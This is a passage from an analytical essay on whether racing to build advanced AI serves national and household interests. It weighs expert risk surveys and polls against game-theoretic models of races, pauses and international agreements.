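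These percentages, from the March 2025 version, look too high for the paper's own assumptions. In the main case, spending a year's output, about $85,000 a person, removes a quarter of the 1 percent risk. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000, less than a third of the cost. The model appears to include only one year's cost for ten years of spending. This doesn't affect the $100,000 value of avoiding a 1 percent risk, but the case for heavy spending depends on finding measures that remove much more risk per dollar.

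Jones gives no weight to future generations in his main case. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue more generally that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes. They think democratic governments can't base policy on the interests of the distant future, because doing so would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

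### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

Estimates of the risk differ enormously, partly because surveys define catastrophe differently. In its 2026 survey, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute asked about a disaster directly caused by AI that kills more than 10 percent of humanity. It put the question to AI experts and to superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions. A Bloomberg article carried by the Greek site insider.gr gives the median answers, in percent:

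| Chance of such a disaster by | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2050 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 2100 | 5 | 2.4 |

Surveys of AI researchers give higher estimates. According to Jones, the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of over 2,500 researchers published in 2024 was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania cites a December 2024 survey on the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment. The median estimate was 10 percent, but a quarter of the researchers put the chance at 1 percent or less and a quarter at 25 percent or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

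Some prominent researchers give similar or higher figures over much shorter periods. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone, potentially within a decade, didn't seem unreasonable. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 percent.

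One of the sceptics' two main objections concerns the surveys. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in one because he thought its questions assumed the viewpoint of people who already feared extinction, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Researchers who share his view may also have declined, which would raise the average estimate.

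The other objection is to the scenarios themselves. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute says that nobody can test the predictions. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, explains that assembling a virus requires the right sequence, temperature and environment, and a single mistake can ruin it. This difficulty is a good reason to doubt that a model could easily kill everyone with a virus, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI could help cause a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity.

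No survey directly measures *r*, the risk that racing adds. The Forecasting Research Institute's results come closest, because experts and superforecasters both roughly doubled their estimates when they assumed rapid AI progress. If the 2050 estimates would also double, rapid progress adds about 2 percentage points to the experts' estimate and 0.9 to the superforecasters'. Racing probably explains only part of that increase, since AI could also progress rapidly without a race between countries.

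If racing did explain all of it, a household with a break-even risk of 0.5 percent would lose from racing if the disaster killed more than about a quarter of people on the experts' figure, or about half on the superforecasters'. An average household that got the full 10 percent gain, with a break-even risk of 2.4 percent, would still gain even if the disaster killed everyone. If leading adds only 2 percent to average consumption and the typical household gets a fifth of that, its break-even risk is 0.1 percent. On the experts' figure, that household would lose from racing even if the disaster killed only a tenth of people.

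So the fourth premise doesn't depend on the very high risk estimates of Hinton or Hubinger. For a typical household, it can hold at risks that cautious forecasters consider plausible, as long as an agreement would remove much of the risk and the gain from leading is mainly income.

### Domination by a rival

If a rival's lead could end in domination, people gain more from leading than income. Let *h* be the chance that a rival in the lead would dominate the country, and *D* the loss to each person if it did. Racing then pays if

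*p* × (*G* + *h* × *D*) > *r* × *L*

Suppose *h* is 5 percent and people would consider life under foreign domination half as good, which makes *D* $5 million. Avoiding domination is then worth $250,000 to each person. With *p* at 1, the break-even risk rises from 2.4 to 4.9 percent for the average household and from 0.5 to 3 percent for a household that gets a fifth of the income gain. Security raises the second household's break-even risk proportionally more because that household gets little of the income but all of the protection. If *h* is only 0.5 percent, the break-even risks are 2.7 and 0.7 percent.

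This is the best objection to the fourth premise, and the evidence can't settle it, because nobody has a reliable estimate of *h*. The chance of domination counts in the comparison only to the extent that racing lowers it. If mutual restraint leaves the American lead unchanged, the United States keeps all the protection that lead provides. A race could also increase the danger of domination at home, if a small group gained control of the winning AI.

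### Harms a country can recover from

Most harm from AI will not be catastrophic, and for lesser harms the comparison usually favours racing. Suppose a cyberattack shuts down payments and hospitals across the United States and costs $340 billion, or about $1,000 a person, without killing anyone. If racing makes one such attack 10 percentage points more likely, each person's expected loss is $100, a tiny fraction of the $48,000 that a fifth of the 10 percent gain is worth. Even one such attack every year for 40 years would cost $40,000, still less than the gain. (If that household's gain were 0.4 percent of consumption, or $240 a year, one attack every four years would cancel it.)

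*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 experts in late 2025. Its definition of catastrophe included any loss of more than $100 billion. The experts thought that, without extra safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks each had a more than 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. With practical safeguards, that was still true of five, including weapons and cyberattacks. If a $100 billion loss fell entirely on the United States, it would cost about $300 a person, so avoiding a 10 percent chance of it would be worth about $30 a person.

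The definition also included a disaster that kills a million people. Spread evenly over the world, that is a 0.012 percent chance of death for each person. At $10 million a life, avoiding it is worth about $1,200 per person, so avoiding a 10 percent chance of such a disaster is worth about $120 per person. Losses of this size justify spending on security and testing, but not giving up a lead worth thousands of dollars to each person.

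### Whose gain, and whose risk

The break-even risk also differs between rich and poor households in the same country. In the earlier example, where leading added an average of $1,000 a year to household income, households in the richest tenth gained an average of about $8,700 a year and those in the poorer half gained $22. If we treat each sum as one person's gain for 40 years, the break-even risk is 3.5 percent for the rich household and 0.009 percent for the poor one. Racing that adds a 1 percent risk of death would therefore benefit the rich household on balance and harm the poor one.

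The real difference is smaller, because people with more money will pay more to stay alive. If someone in the richest tenth values their life at $30 million, the break-even risk falls to 1.2 percent. Jones similarly argues that poorer people have more reason to gamble for the same percentage rise in consumption, but leading in AI doesn't raise their consumption by the same percentage.

Winning can also bring political leaders and heads of AI companies power and prestige that their fellow citizens don't share. A politician who expects to leave office in a few years may give too little weight to a disaster that would happen later. But a catastrophe that killed everyone else would kill these leaders too, so they have reason to avoid the gravest risks.

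Polls suggest that most Americans would like AI to develop more slowly. In an AP-NORC poll, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, and slightly fewer than half did about competing with China. In a Fox News poll in January, six in ten registered voters had said the use of AI was moving too quickly (Fox News, *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?*, 2026).

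TechRadar's *most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* also reports that 64 percent of Americans feel AI won't benefit everybody. AI researchers have similar concerns about pace. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) cites a new survey in which more than half of them favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

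Pollsters rarely ask people to choose between safety and leading in AI. When a December 2025 poll did, eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to AI and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. The question didn't mention possible drawbacks of a careful approach. The AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation, found that 65 percent of respondents wanted American companies to pace AI development even if China didn't agree to, according to NDTV.

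CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a September poll of 2,051 American adults, found that people wanted to slow AI down but not stop it, and that most thought the United States must develop AI faster than China.

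## When self-interest leads states to race and when to hold back

Americans who want slower AI development but also want to stay ahead of China can have both only if China slows down too. Whether either government would hold back, even if it expected the other to do the same, depends on what each stands to gain and lose. Researchers have built formal models of AI races to work this out. Most of their disagreements are about how much better it is to win than to lose, how much speed a country gains by skipping precautions, and how a catastrophe compares with losing.

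### Cutting corners to win

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates its model, in which several teams race to build transformative AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that no disaster follows.

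A team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the *winner's advantage*. *W* is 0 if losing is as good as winning and 1 if the loser gets nothing. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, which is also roughly the follower's expected payoff. If the follower lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *W*). The follower therefore does better by overtaking whenever *sW* is greater than Δ, so the leader can't choose a safety level above Δ/*W* without giving the follower a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and a winner's advantage of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If the winner's advantage is 0.5, the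 leader can double its safety and the chance of disaster falls to 60 percent. If the winner's advantage is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

A long lead and a small winner's advantage therefore both make the race safer. But when *W* is 1, losing safely and dying in a disaster are both worth 0, so a team that expects to lose is no worse off if its recklessness causes a disaster. In later models, a catastrophe can be much worse than losing, which can change the players' incentives.

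### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon 2025), models two countries that each choose once between a careful pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one country develops AGI and gets a payoff of *F*, while the other gets *S*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of developing it, but a careful country facing an accelerating one does so only with probability *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

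Suppose, with invented numbers, that *F* is 100, *S* is 40, *x* is 0.2 and *c* is 10. Country A's result comes first in each cell:

| | B is careful | B accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 70, 70 | 42, 78 |
| **A accelerates** | 78, 42 | 60, 60 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* rises to 25, mutual care is still worth 70, but accelerating alone brings only 63, so neither country wants to break away. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because it gives each country 45, while a country that was careful alone would get 27. The game is now a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. It remains a prisoner's dilemma as long as

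(0.5 − *x*)(*F* − *S*) > *c*

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival is careful, 18 in the example. Sharing the gains can also remove the incentive to accelerate alone. If the trailing country got 70 instead of 40, accelerating alone would gain a country only 9, less than the original loss of 10.

In this model, mutual acceleration is stable no matter how large *c* is. Once one country accelerates, both bear the full cost, so the other gains no safety by being careful.

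*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which a state would rather not build superintelligence if it trusted its rival not to. The paper starts from two assumptions that people who favour racing already make, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. If both are true, a rival would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. An AI able to defeat a superpower would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control, and the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government.

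Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint and 1 each for mutual racing. If only one country races, their printed table gives the racer 0 and the other country 2, which would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did. Their argument requires swapping those two numbers. With the swap, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is more than one in nine. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, that chance would have to be more than one in two. The more both countries prefer mutual restraint, the less sure of each other they need to be, which is why Katzke and Futerman think imperfect verification could be enough.

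They also give an example in which a state would still race. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider Chinese domination as bad as loss of control, they should build it. An agreement that cut the chance of China building it to below 10 percent would reverse that choice.

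In the RAND formula, a decisive military advantage increases *F* − *S*, which favours racing, while the dangers that Katzke and Futerman describe increase *c*. The race is a stag hunt only if the dangers outweigh the extra chance of winning the larger prize. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to think *c* is large, but they take no position on how likely loss of control is, so they can't show that *c* is large enough to meet this condition.

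### How bad a catastrophe has to be

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint without peer review, calculate how bad a catastrophe has to be before self-interested states hold back. In their model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. The outcome depends on five quantities:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead.
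- The winner's advantage, *W*, has the same meaning as before.
- The cost of catastrophe, *C*, is a multiple of the value of a safe win, which is 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is higher when capability is a poorer guide to who will win.
- Safety, *s*, is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a racer that wins causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time.

A state with safety *sᵢ* whose rival has safety *sⱼ* can expect

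P(win) × [*sᵢ* − (1 − *sᵢ*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*sⱼ*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *sⱼ*)*C*]

If the state wins, its own safety determines whether it gets 1 or loses *C*. If the rival wins, the rival's safety determines whether the state gets 1 − *W* or loses *C*. A state that pauses takes full precautions but stays in the race, so one of the two states still wins if both pause.

Equal rivals each have a 50 percent chance of winning if they make the same choice. A state that races against one that pauses wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*b*)), where *b* = (1 − *s*)/σ is the boost from racing. With σ at 0.1, *b* is 1.5 and the racer wins 82 percent of the time. If *W* is 1 and *C* is 2, the payoffs are:

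| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.06, 0.45 |
| **A races** | 0.45, −0.06 | 0.13, 0.13 |

This is a stag hunt. For equal rivals, a state should pause when its rival pauses if

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − e^(−*b*)) / (2(1 − *s*)) − 1

and should pause even when its rival races if

*C* ≥ *sW*(e^*b* − 1) / (2(1 − *s*)) − 1

When *W* is 1, these thresholds are 1.59 and 8.86. Below 1.59, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call *preemption*. Between 1.59 and 8.86, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, and the result depends on *trust*. Above 8.86, both states pause regardless of what they expect each other to do, which is *safe harmony*.

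### The follower's temptation

Unequal rivals can also end up in *subversion*, where the leader pauses and the follower races. If the capability gap is 0.2, the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning when both make the same choice. Racing while the leader pauses raises the follower's chance from 12 to 38 percent. With *W* at 1, this is worth the risk to the follower unless the harm from a catastrophe is at least 3.56 times the value of a safe win. The leader would pause even against a racing follower once the harm reached 1.35 times that value, so only the follower races between 1.35 and 3.56.

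The leader's pause still makes everyone safer. The chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if both states race but less than 6 percent if only the follower races, because the careful leader wins most of the time. But pausing lowers the leader's chance of winning from 88 to 62 percent.

When one state has a clear lead, both pause once the cost exceeds 3.56. Equals need a cost of 8.86 before each pauses regardless of what the other does, so a clear lead can make mutual restraint more secure. But the model doesn't measure the gap in months, so it doesn't show whether America's lead of about seven months is large enough to have this effect or would instead tempt China to race while the United States paused.

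### What the loser gets

The winner's advantage strongly affects all these results. For equal rivals, the thresholds are 2.59*W* − 1 and 9.86*W* − 1, so halving *W* from 1, where the winner takes everything, to 0.5 reduces them from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.29 and 3.93. It also reduces how sure a state must be that its rival will pause before it should pause too. If *C* is 2, the minimum falls from 79 percent to about 20 percent.

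The more the loser shares in the gains, the easier mutual restraint becomes. In the earlier national account with profits at 10 of 100, the gain from leading was 8 out of 30.5, which implies a winner's advantage (*W*) of 0.26. At that level, each state would pause if the other did, even if the only harm from a catastrophe were the loss of the prize. If the leader excluded foreigners, the follower would get nothing and *W* would be 1.

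The evidence that a leading country keeps only part of the gain from AI suggests that restraint is in its interest more often than talk of a race implies. Withholding AI from other countries weakens their case for restraint. When the United States cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models in June 2026, it gave other governments reason to expect that they would lose more by coming second.

But income is only part of *W*, because losing could also mean foreign domination. Jones's model of AI risk gives a rough sense of how much this matters. With γ at 2, its scale puts death at 0, life today at 6 and the maximum at 7. If the winner reaches 7 and the loser stays at 6, winning is worth 1 more than losing and death means a loss of 6, so *C* is 6 and equal rivals are in a stag hunt.

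If losing meant certain domination and a life half as good, losing would be worth 3. Winning would be worth 4 more than that and death only 3 less, so *C* would fall to 0.75 and both states would race. On these assumptions, the game changes when the loser's chance of being dominated passes about 57 percent. A government that thinks a rival's victory probably means subjugation will therefore see a prisoner's dilemma, while a less fearful one will see a stag hunt. Profit-sharing would do little to reassure the more fearful government, because income is not its main worry.

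### The assumed 15 percent risk

Roussel and colleagues based the 15 percent on surveys of researchers, which measure the total danger from AI rather than the danger that racing adds. Their model also assumes that pausing removes all the risk. This table shows how the thresholds for equal rivals change with other assumptions:

| Case | Cost at which a state pauses if its rival does | Cost at which it pauses regardless |
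|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1, risk 15 percent | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Winner's advantage 0.5 | 0.29 | 3.93 |
| Uncertainty 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Risk 5 percent | 2.93 | 5.16 |
| Risk 30 percent | 0.58 | 21.27 |

More uncertainty about who will win makes it easier for states to pause, whether together or alone, because cutting corners then gives less of an advantage. Raising the risk to 30 percent makes states more willing to pause together but much less willing to pause alone. In the model, a state that accepts twice the risk also gets twice the boost from racing, so a rival that pauses alone falls further behind.

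If the boost stayed the same when the risk doubled, both thresholds would fall to 0.29 and 3.06 respectively. So the table's last row depends on the assumption that more dangerous development is also faster. That may be true of skipping tests, but much less so of poor security, which could let a rival steal the model.

Roussel and colleagues think states increasingly expect a catastrophe to do them serious harm. Their evidence includes public warnings from researchers, the Bletchley summit of 2023 and new government safety institutes. Some of this evidence is out of date. President Trump revoked one of their examples, President Biden's executive order on AI safety, on his first day back in office in January 2025.

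### A race of many rounds

States in this model choose their pace once, but real states can watch each other and change course, which gives each a reason to hold back now so that its rival keeps holding back later. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a race with many rounds, in which teams can take or skip precautions in each one and share the market according to their speed. But a disaster in that race harms only the teams that took the risk, so the paper describes a company ruined by its own faulty product better than it describes a pandemic.

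Abraham and colleagues also extend their game to many rounds and add the ordinary returns that countries earn from AI while neither has AGI. In the earlier example, with *c* at 10, accelerating alone was worth 8 more than mutual care. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, countries that commit to one pace can sustain mutual care as long as it earns each of them at least 0.9 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 percent, the difference must be at least 8. Cooperation becomes harder as AGI seems closer, unless the countries also become more worried about the danger.

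Repeated interaction doesn't always make rival states more likely to cooperate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. In Root's models, adding repeated play, powerful new weapons or the option of striking first makes the rivalry worse. Conditions that could support cooperation appear only when he adds existential and other large-scale risks that build up over time.

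*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how rivals respond to each other. In its model, two firms choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), while safety advances at its own fixed speed, *g*. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. *Pacing* means advancing only as fast as safety does.

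Each firm's profit grows at a rate α from its own progress and shrinks at a rate β from its rival's. Suppose α is 10 percent a year at full speed, β is 5 percent and safety moves at half speed. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profit grows by (1 − *g*)(α − β), or 2.5 percentage points, more a year. A firm that slows to the pace of safety while its rival keeps racing gives up (1 − *g*)α, or 5 points of growth a year. These two figures divide the outcomes:

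| Yearly risk of disaster from racing | Stable patterns |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5 percent | Racing |
| 2.5 to 5 percent | Racing and pacing |
| Above 5 percent | Pacing |

(If the risk rises as the firms get further ahead of safety, the relevant figure is the constant risk that would make racing equally valuable.)

In the middle range, each firm will pace if it expects the other to, but neither can make the other pace just by slowing down. Faster safety research lowers both limits of this range. If safety moves at nine-tenths of full speed, pacing becomes possible at a risk of 0.5 percent a year, because racing then gains the firms little. When the danger grows over time, a leader who looks only to the next election has more reason to race than one who gives more weight to the future.

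Reducing rivalry has a more complicated effect here than in the model of Roussel and colleagues. If one firm's progress did not harm the other, β would be 0 and both limits would be 5 percent. The firms would no longer get stuck in a race they both regretted. But they would race at risks of 3 or 4 percent, where pacing was possible before, because racing would be worth more to both. Sharing the gains makes restraint easier mainly when it reduces the reward for beating a rival without increasing the reward for going fast together.

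### Hidden progress and trust

Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide what they are doing. In a version of the model by Fudenberg and Koh, a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys it, after a fixed delay, so a firm that abandons pacing can race unseen during that time. If pacing for safety means working at half speed, a six-month delay lets the racing firm build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond.

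When the risk is low, pacing is unstable however short the delay in detecting that a state is racing ahead. When the risk is moderate, pacing lasts only if that delay is short, and when the risk is high, pacing can survive any delay. American companies already create such a delay by keeping new models in-house, and letting outside evaluators track that work would shorten it.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that knowing more about a rival's capability could make a race more dangerous. In their model, each team chooses only once, so it uses the information only to work out how much safety it must give up. When rivals can respond to each other, the same information also helps them catch cheating.

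Even then, faster detection can do harm. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that can stop permanently but aren't sure whether their rival is one that never stops. If trust is low, the firms race until disaster strikes. At moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster, and at high trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever is small. Small improvements in detection can undermine an early stop at moderate trust, because each firm would rather wait for the other to stop first. If detection is fast enough, stopping first becomes safe again, because the rival will notice and follow almost immediately.

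### Racing for a prize not worth having

Rivals may race to build AGI even when they expect it to do them more harm than good. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the market becomes more fragmented, firms shift resources from safety to speed. Beyond a critical market size, they race for AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value.

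Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner if it is safe, has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a disaster costs every firm 500. Winning has an expected value of 80 − 100, or −20, while losing to another firm has an expected value of −100. A firm that is sure someone will build AGI would therefore rather win. As Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026), a disaster affects firms whether or not they are in the market, so they "may as well participate". This could be why some company leaders warn about AI and ask for regulation while still investing in it.

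In the same model, if one firm can credibly commit to going more slowly and safely, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A publicly funded project that put safety first could have a similar effect on private developers.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that a state can be better off deploying AGI first even when a catastrophe would harm both states equally. Let *V* be the value of AGI, π the chance that it is safe, *D* each state's loss from a catastrophe and *I* the cost of deploying. If the winner takes everything, the state that deploys first can expect π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*, and the other can expect −(1 − π)*D*. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same for both, so going first is better than going second whenever *V* is greater than *I*/π, however large *D* is.

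With π at 0.8, *I* at 8 and *D* at 200, states deploy AGI once it is worth more than 10, although deploying it has a positive expected value only above 60. Tan calls the range between 10 and 60 the *suicide region*. Doubling *D* raises the upper limit to 110 but leaves the lower one at 10, so a worse catastrophe widens the region.

Tan concludes that smaller disasters would not stop the race, because the winner would still take everything. In the example, a disaster that convinced both states that AGI had only a 40 percent chance of being safe would raise the point at which they deploy only from 10 to 20. A state that thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's has even more reason to go first. If it thinks its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 percent chance, preventing the rival from deploying is worth an extra 20 to it, and this amount grows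 with *D*. Both states can believe their own AGI would be safer, though at most one can be right.

Sharing the prize can eliminate the suicide region, but in this example only if the loser gets about 45 percent of it. That condition is much stricter than in Roussel and colleagues' model, where even a modest share for the loser makes a mutual pause easier.

Tan's result depends on comparing going first with going second when a rival is about to deploy. It does not cover the option of both states waiting. If one state's waiting leads its rival to wait too, both gain time for safety research, the chance of catastrophe falls and *D* no longer cancels out. His model is therefore a better guide to the last days of a race that is already out of control than to whether the race must reach that point. It also gives states a good reason to agree on restraint early, since warnings may come too late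 to change what they do.

### From firms to states

The models of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues and of Fudenberg and Koh are about firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The two countries face the same basic problem, since a disaster would hurt both and each can respond to what it sees the other do. But in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a disaster costs a firm only its future profits, while a government that cares about its people would also count the lives lost. That should make states willing to hold back at lower levels of risk than firms.

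Fear of domination has the opposite effect. A firm that loses a race can sell its assets, and its staff can work for the winner, but a defeated state may have no such choice. Unlike these firms, states can also attack or sabotage each other's projects. The threat of this could deter a state from racing or, as in Root's models, make the rivalry more dangerous.

The danger from a crowded market is mostly domestic, because only two countries are close to the frontier but several companies compete within each. A government could reduce that danger without a treaty by imposing common safety rules on its own developers, though it would have to accept any resulting slowdown relative to foreign rivals.

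### Evidence that would tell the games apart

Countries would race in a prisoner's dilemma, in a stag hunt with too little trust, and in Tan's suicide region, so the fact that they are racing now doesn't show which game they are in. The games differ in what a country would do if it had good evidence that its rival had stopped. In a stag hunt it would stop too, while in a prisoner's dilemma it would keep racing and take the lead.

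Statements by company leaders suggest that the AI race is a stag hunt. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh recount that an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said, and Amodei agreed. But leaders who planned to keep racing would also want rivals to believe they would pause, so the answers are weak evidence. They also come from companies, and governments may have different aims.

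Several of the models' assumptions are easier to check:

- Prices and access show how much a follower gets. If the leader keeps selling its best models abroad, the economic part of the winner's advantage is small.
- Developers' records could show how much time safety work costs. If full testing delays a model by two weeks, cutting corners gains a country little against a lead of seven months.
- The gap between finishing a model internally and announcing it shows how long a cheat could stay hidden.
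- Comparable tests of American and Chinese models could show whether either country has good grounds for thinking its own AI is safer.

None of these would reveal how much a government fears domination, and that fear alone can determine whether states race or hold back. The best evidence would come from making a sacrifice, such as slowing a domestic project in a way the rival could confirm, and watching whether the rival slowed down or sped up. A leading state could try this on a small scale for a few weeks without risking most of its lead.

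## Why states struggle to make and keep AI agreements

Two governments can both prefer mutual restraint to a race and still fail to agree on it. They have to settle who gives up what, and then each has to comply even though no court can force it to. Most of what researchers know about these problems comes from treaties on trade, arms and the environment, which have a much longer record than AI diplomacy.

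### Treaties without an enforcer

A *self-enforcing agreement* is a treaty that each party joins and obeys out of self-interest. Barrett (1994) asked in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* how much such treaties can achieve. Barrett points out that nobody can force a country to join and that members can withdraw, so a treaty lasts only if no member would do better outside it.

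A simplified version of the theory shows why that is so restrictive. Suppose each of 20 countries can adopt a safeguard that costs it 10 and is worth 4 to every country, including itself. Treaty members decide together and count the benefits to all members. Two members would not adopt safeguards, because each safeguard would be worth only 8 to the pair, but three members would, because each would be worth 12 to the group. If one of the three leaves, the other two stop, so the leaver saves 10 but loses 12. If a fourth country joins, however, it gains by leaving, because the other three keep their safeguards and it saves 10 while losing only the 4 from its own. The treaty therefore stays at three members.

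If the safeguard is worth only 0.6 to each country, it takes 17 members to make it worthwhile, so nearly everyone joins a treaty that achieves very little:

| Worth of one safeguard to each country | Members | Total gain from the treaty | Gain if all 20 took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 210 | 1,400 |
| 0.6 | 17 | 34 | 40 |

Treaties thus tend to require either large commitments from a few countries or small commitments from many. Barrett concludes that when many countries share a problem, treaties can achieve little more than those countries would achieve separately.

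This is more encouraging for slowing frontier AI than for most other tasks that need cooperation, because only two countries are close to the frontier. In the earlier example, where testing costs a country 10, saves it 6 and saves its rival 9, a treaty between the two is self-enforcing as long as each would stop testing once it saw the other stop, because quitting would then reduce a country's net benefit from 5 to 0. But more countries will need to take part as the technology spreads. An agreement on securing dangerous models that needs two signatures today may need ten in a few years, and by then Barrett's pessimistic conclusion will apply.

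### Why a long future makes bargaining harder

The usual reason given for why states would resist cheating is that they will deal with each other again. In the same example, a country that cheats gets 9 once instead of 5, and then 0 in every later round because its rival stops testing too. Cheating is the better choice only if the chance of another round is below four in nine. A deal is therefore easier to enforce when the relationship is likely to last longer.

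Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, showed that a long future can also make agreements harder to reach. In his model, states first bargain over which deal to adopt, then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they decide whether to keep it. If they expect the deal to last, its terms matter more, so each has more reason to hold out for better ones.

The longer an agreement's terms will matter, the longer it can be worth holding out for better ones. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 a year in total, and the only question is which country gets 6 and which gets 4. If the terms will matter for three years, a country that accepts the worse ones at once gets 12. It also gets 12 if it holds out for a year and then gets the better terms, so it won't hold out for longer than that. If the terms will matter for 30 years, it can hold out for up to ten years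 before it would have done better to accept the worse terms at once. Until they agree, the two countries together lose 10 a year. Fearon thought this helped explain the long standoffs in trade and arms control talks.

The terms of an AI agreement may decide which country is ahead, and the effects could last a very long time. For example, a cap on capability could let the country behind catch up, while a proportional slowdown could preserve the leader's advantage. Leaders who think AI will settle the ranking of countries for decades have good reason to hold out for better terms, even though the American lead is only months long. Neither government knows how much the other fears a race, and each can gain by pretending to fear it less.

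Governments would risk less by signing short agreements. Two governments that can't agree on permanent limits might accept six months of joint testing, followed by a new negotiation. But a country has little to lose by cheating in the last few weeks unless it expects the agreement to continue.

### A danger point nobody can locate

Fear of a shared disaster can keep countries to an agreement that no one enforces, but only if they know roughly where the threshold for disaster lies. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this in an experiment with 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, reported in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012).

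The students played in groups of ten. Each had ten chips that cost €0.10 each to contribute to a common project and ten that cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each player. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Before contributing, the players proposed a group target and pledged what they would give, but neither was binding. In some groups the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20. In others the number of chips needed to avoid the loss was uncertain, anywhere from 100 to 200.

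Groups mostly avoided the danger point when they knew where it was, and uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. When they didn't know where it was, they proposed less than they needed to be safe, pledged less than their share of the proposed amount, and then gave less than they had pledged.

In a later experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied the amount of uncertainty. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, summarise the results, with ten groups in each row:

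| Danger point, in chips | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 |
| Between 145 and 155 | 4 |
| Between 140 and 160 | 0 |
| Between 135 and 165 | 0 |
| Between 100 and 200 | 0 |

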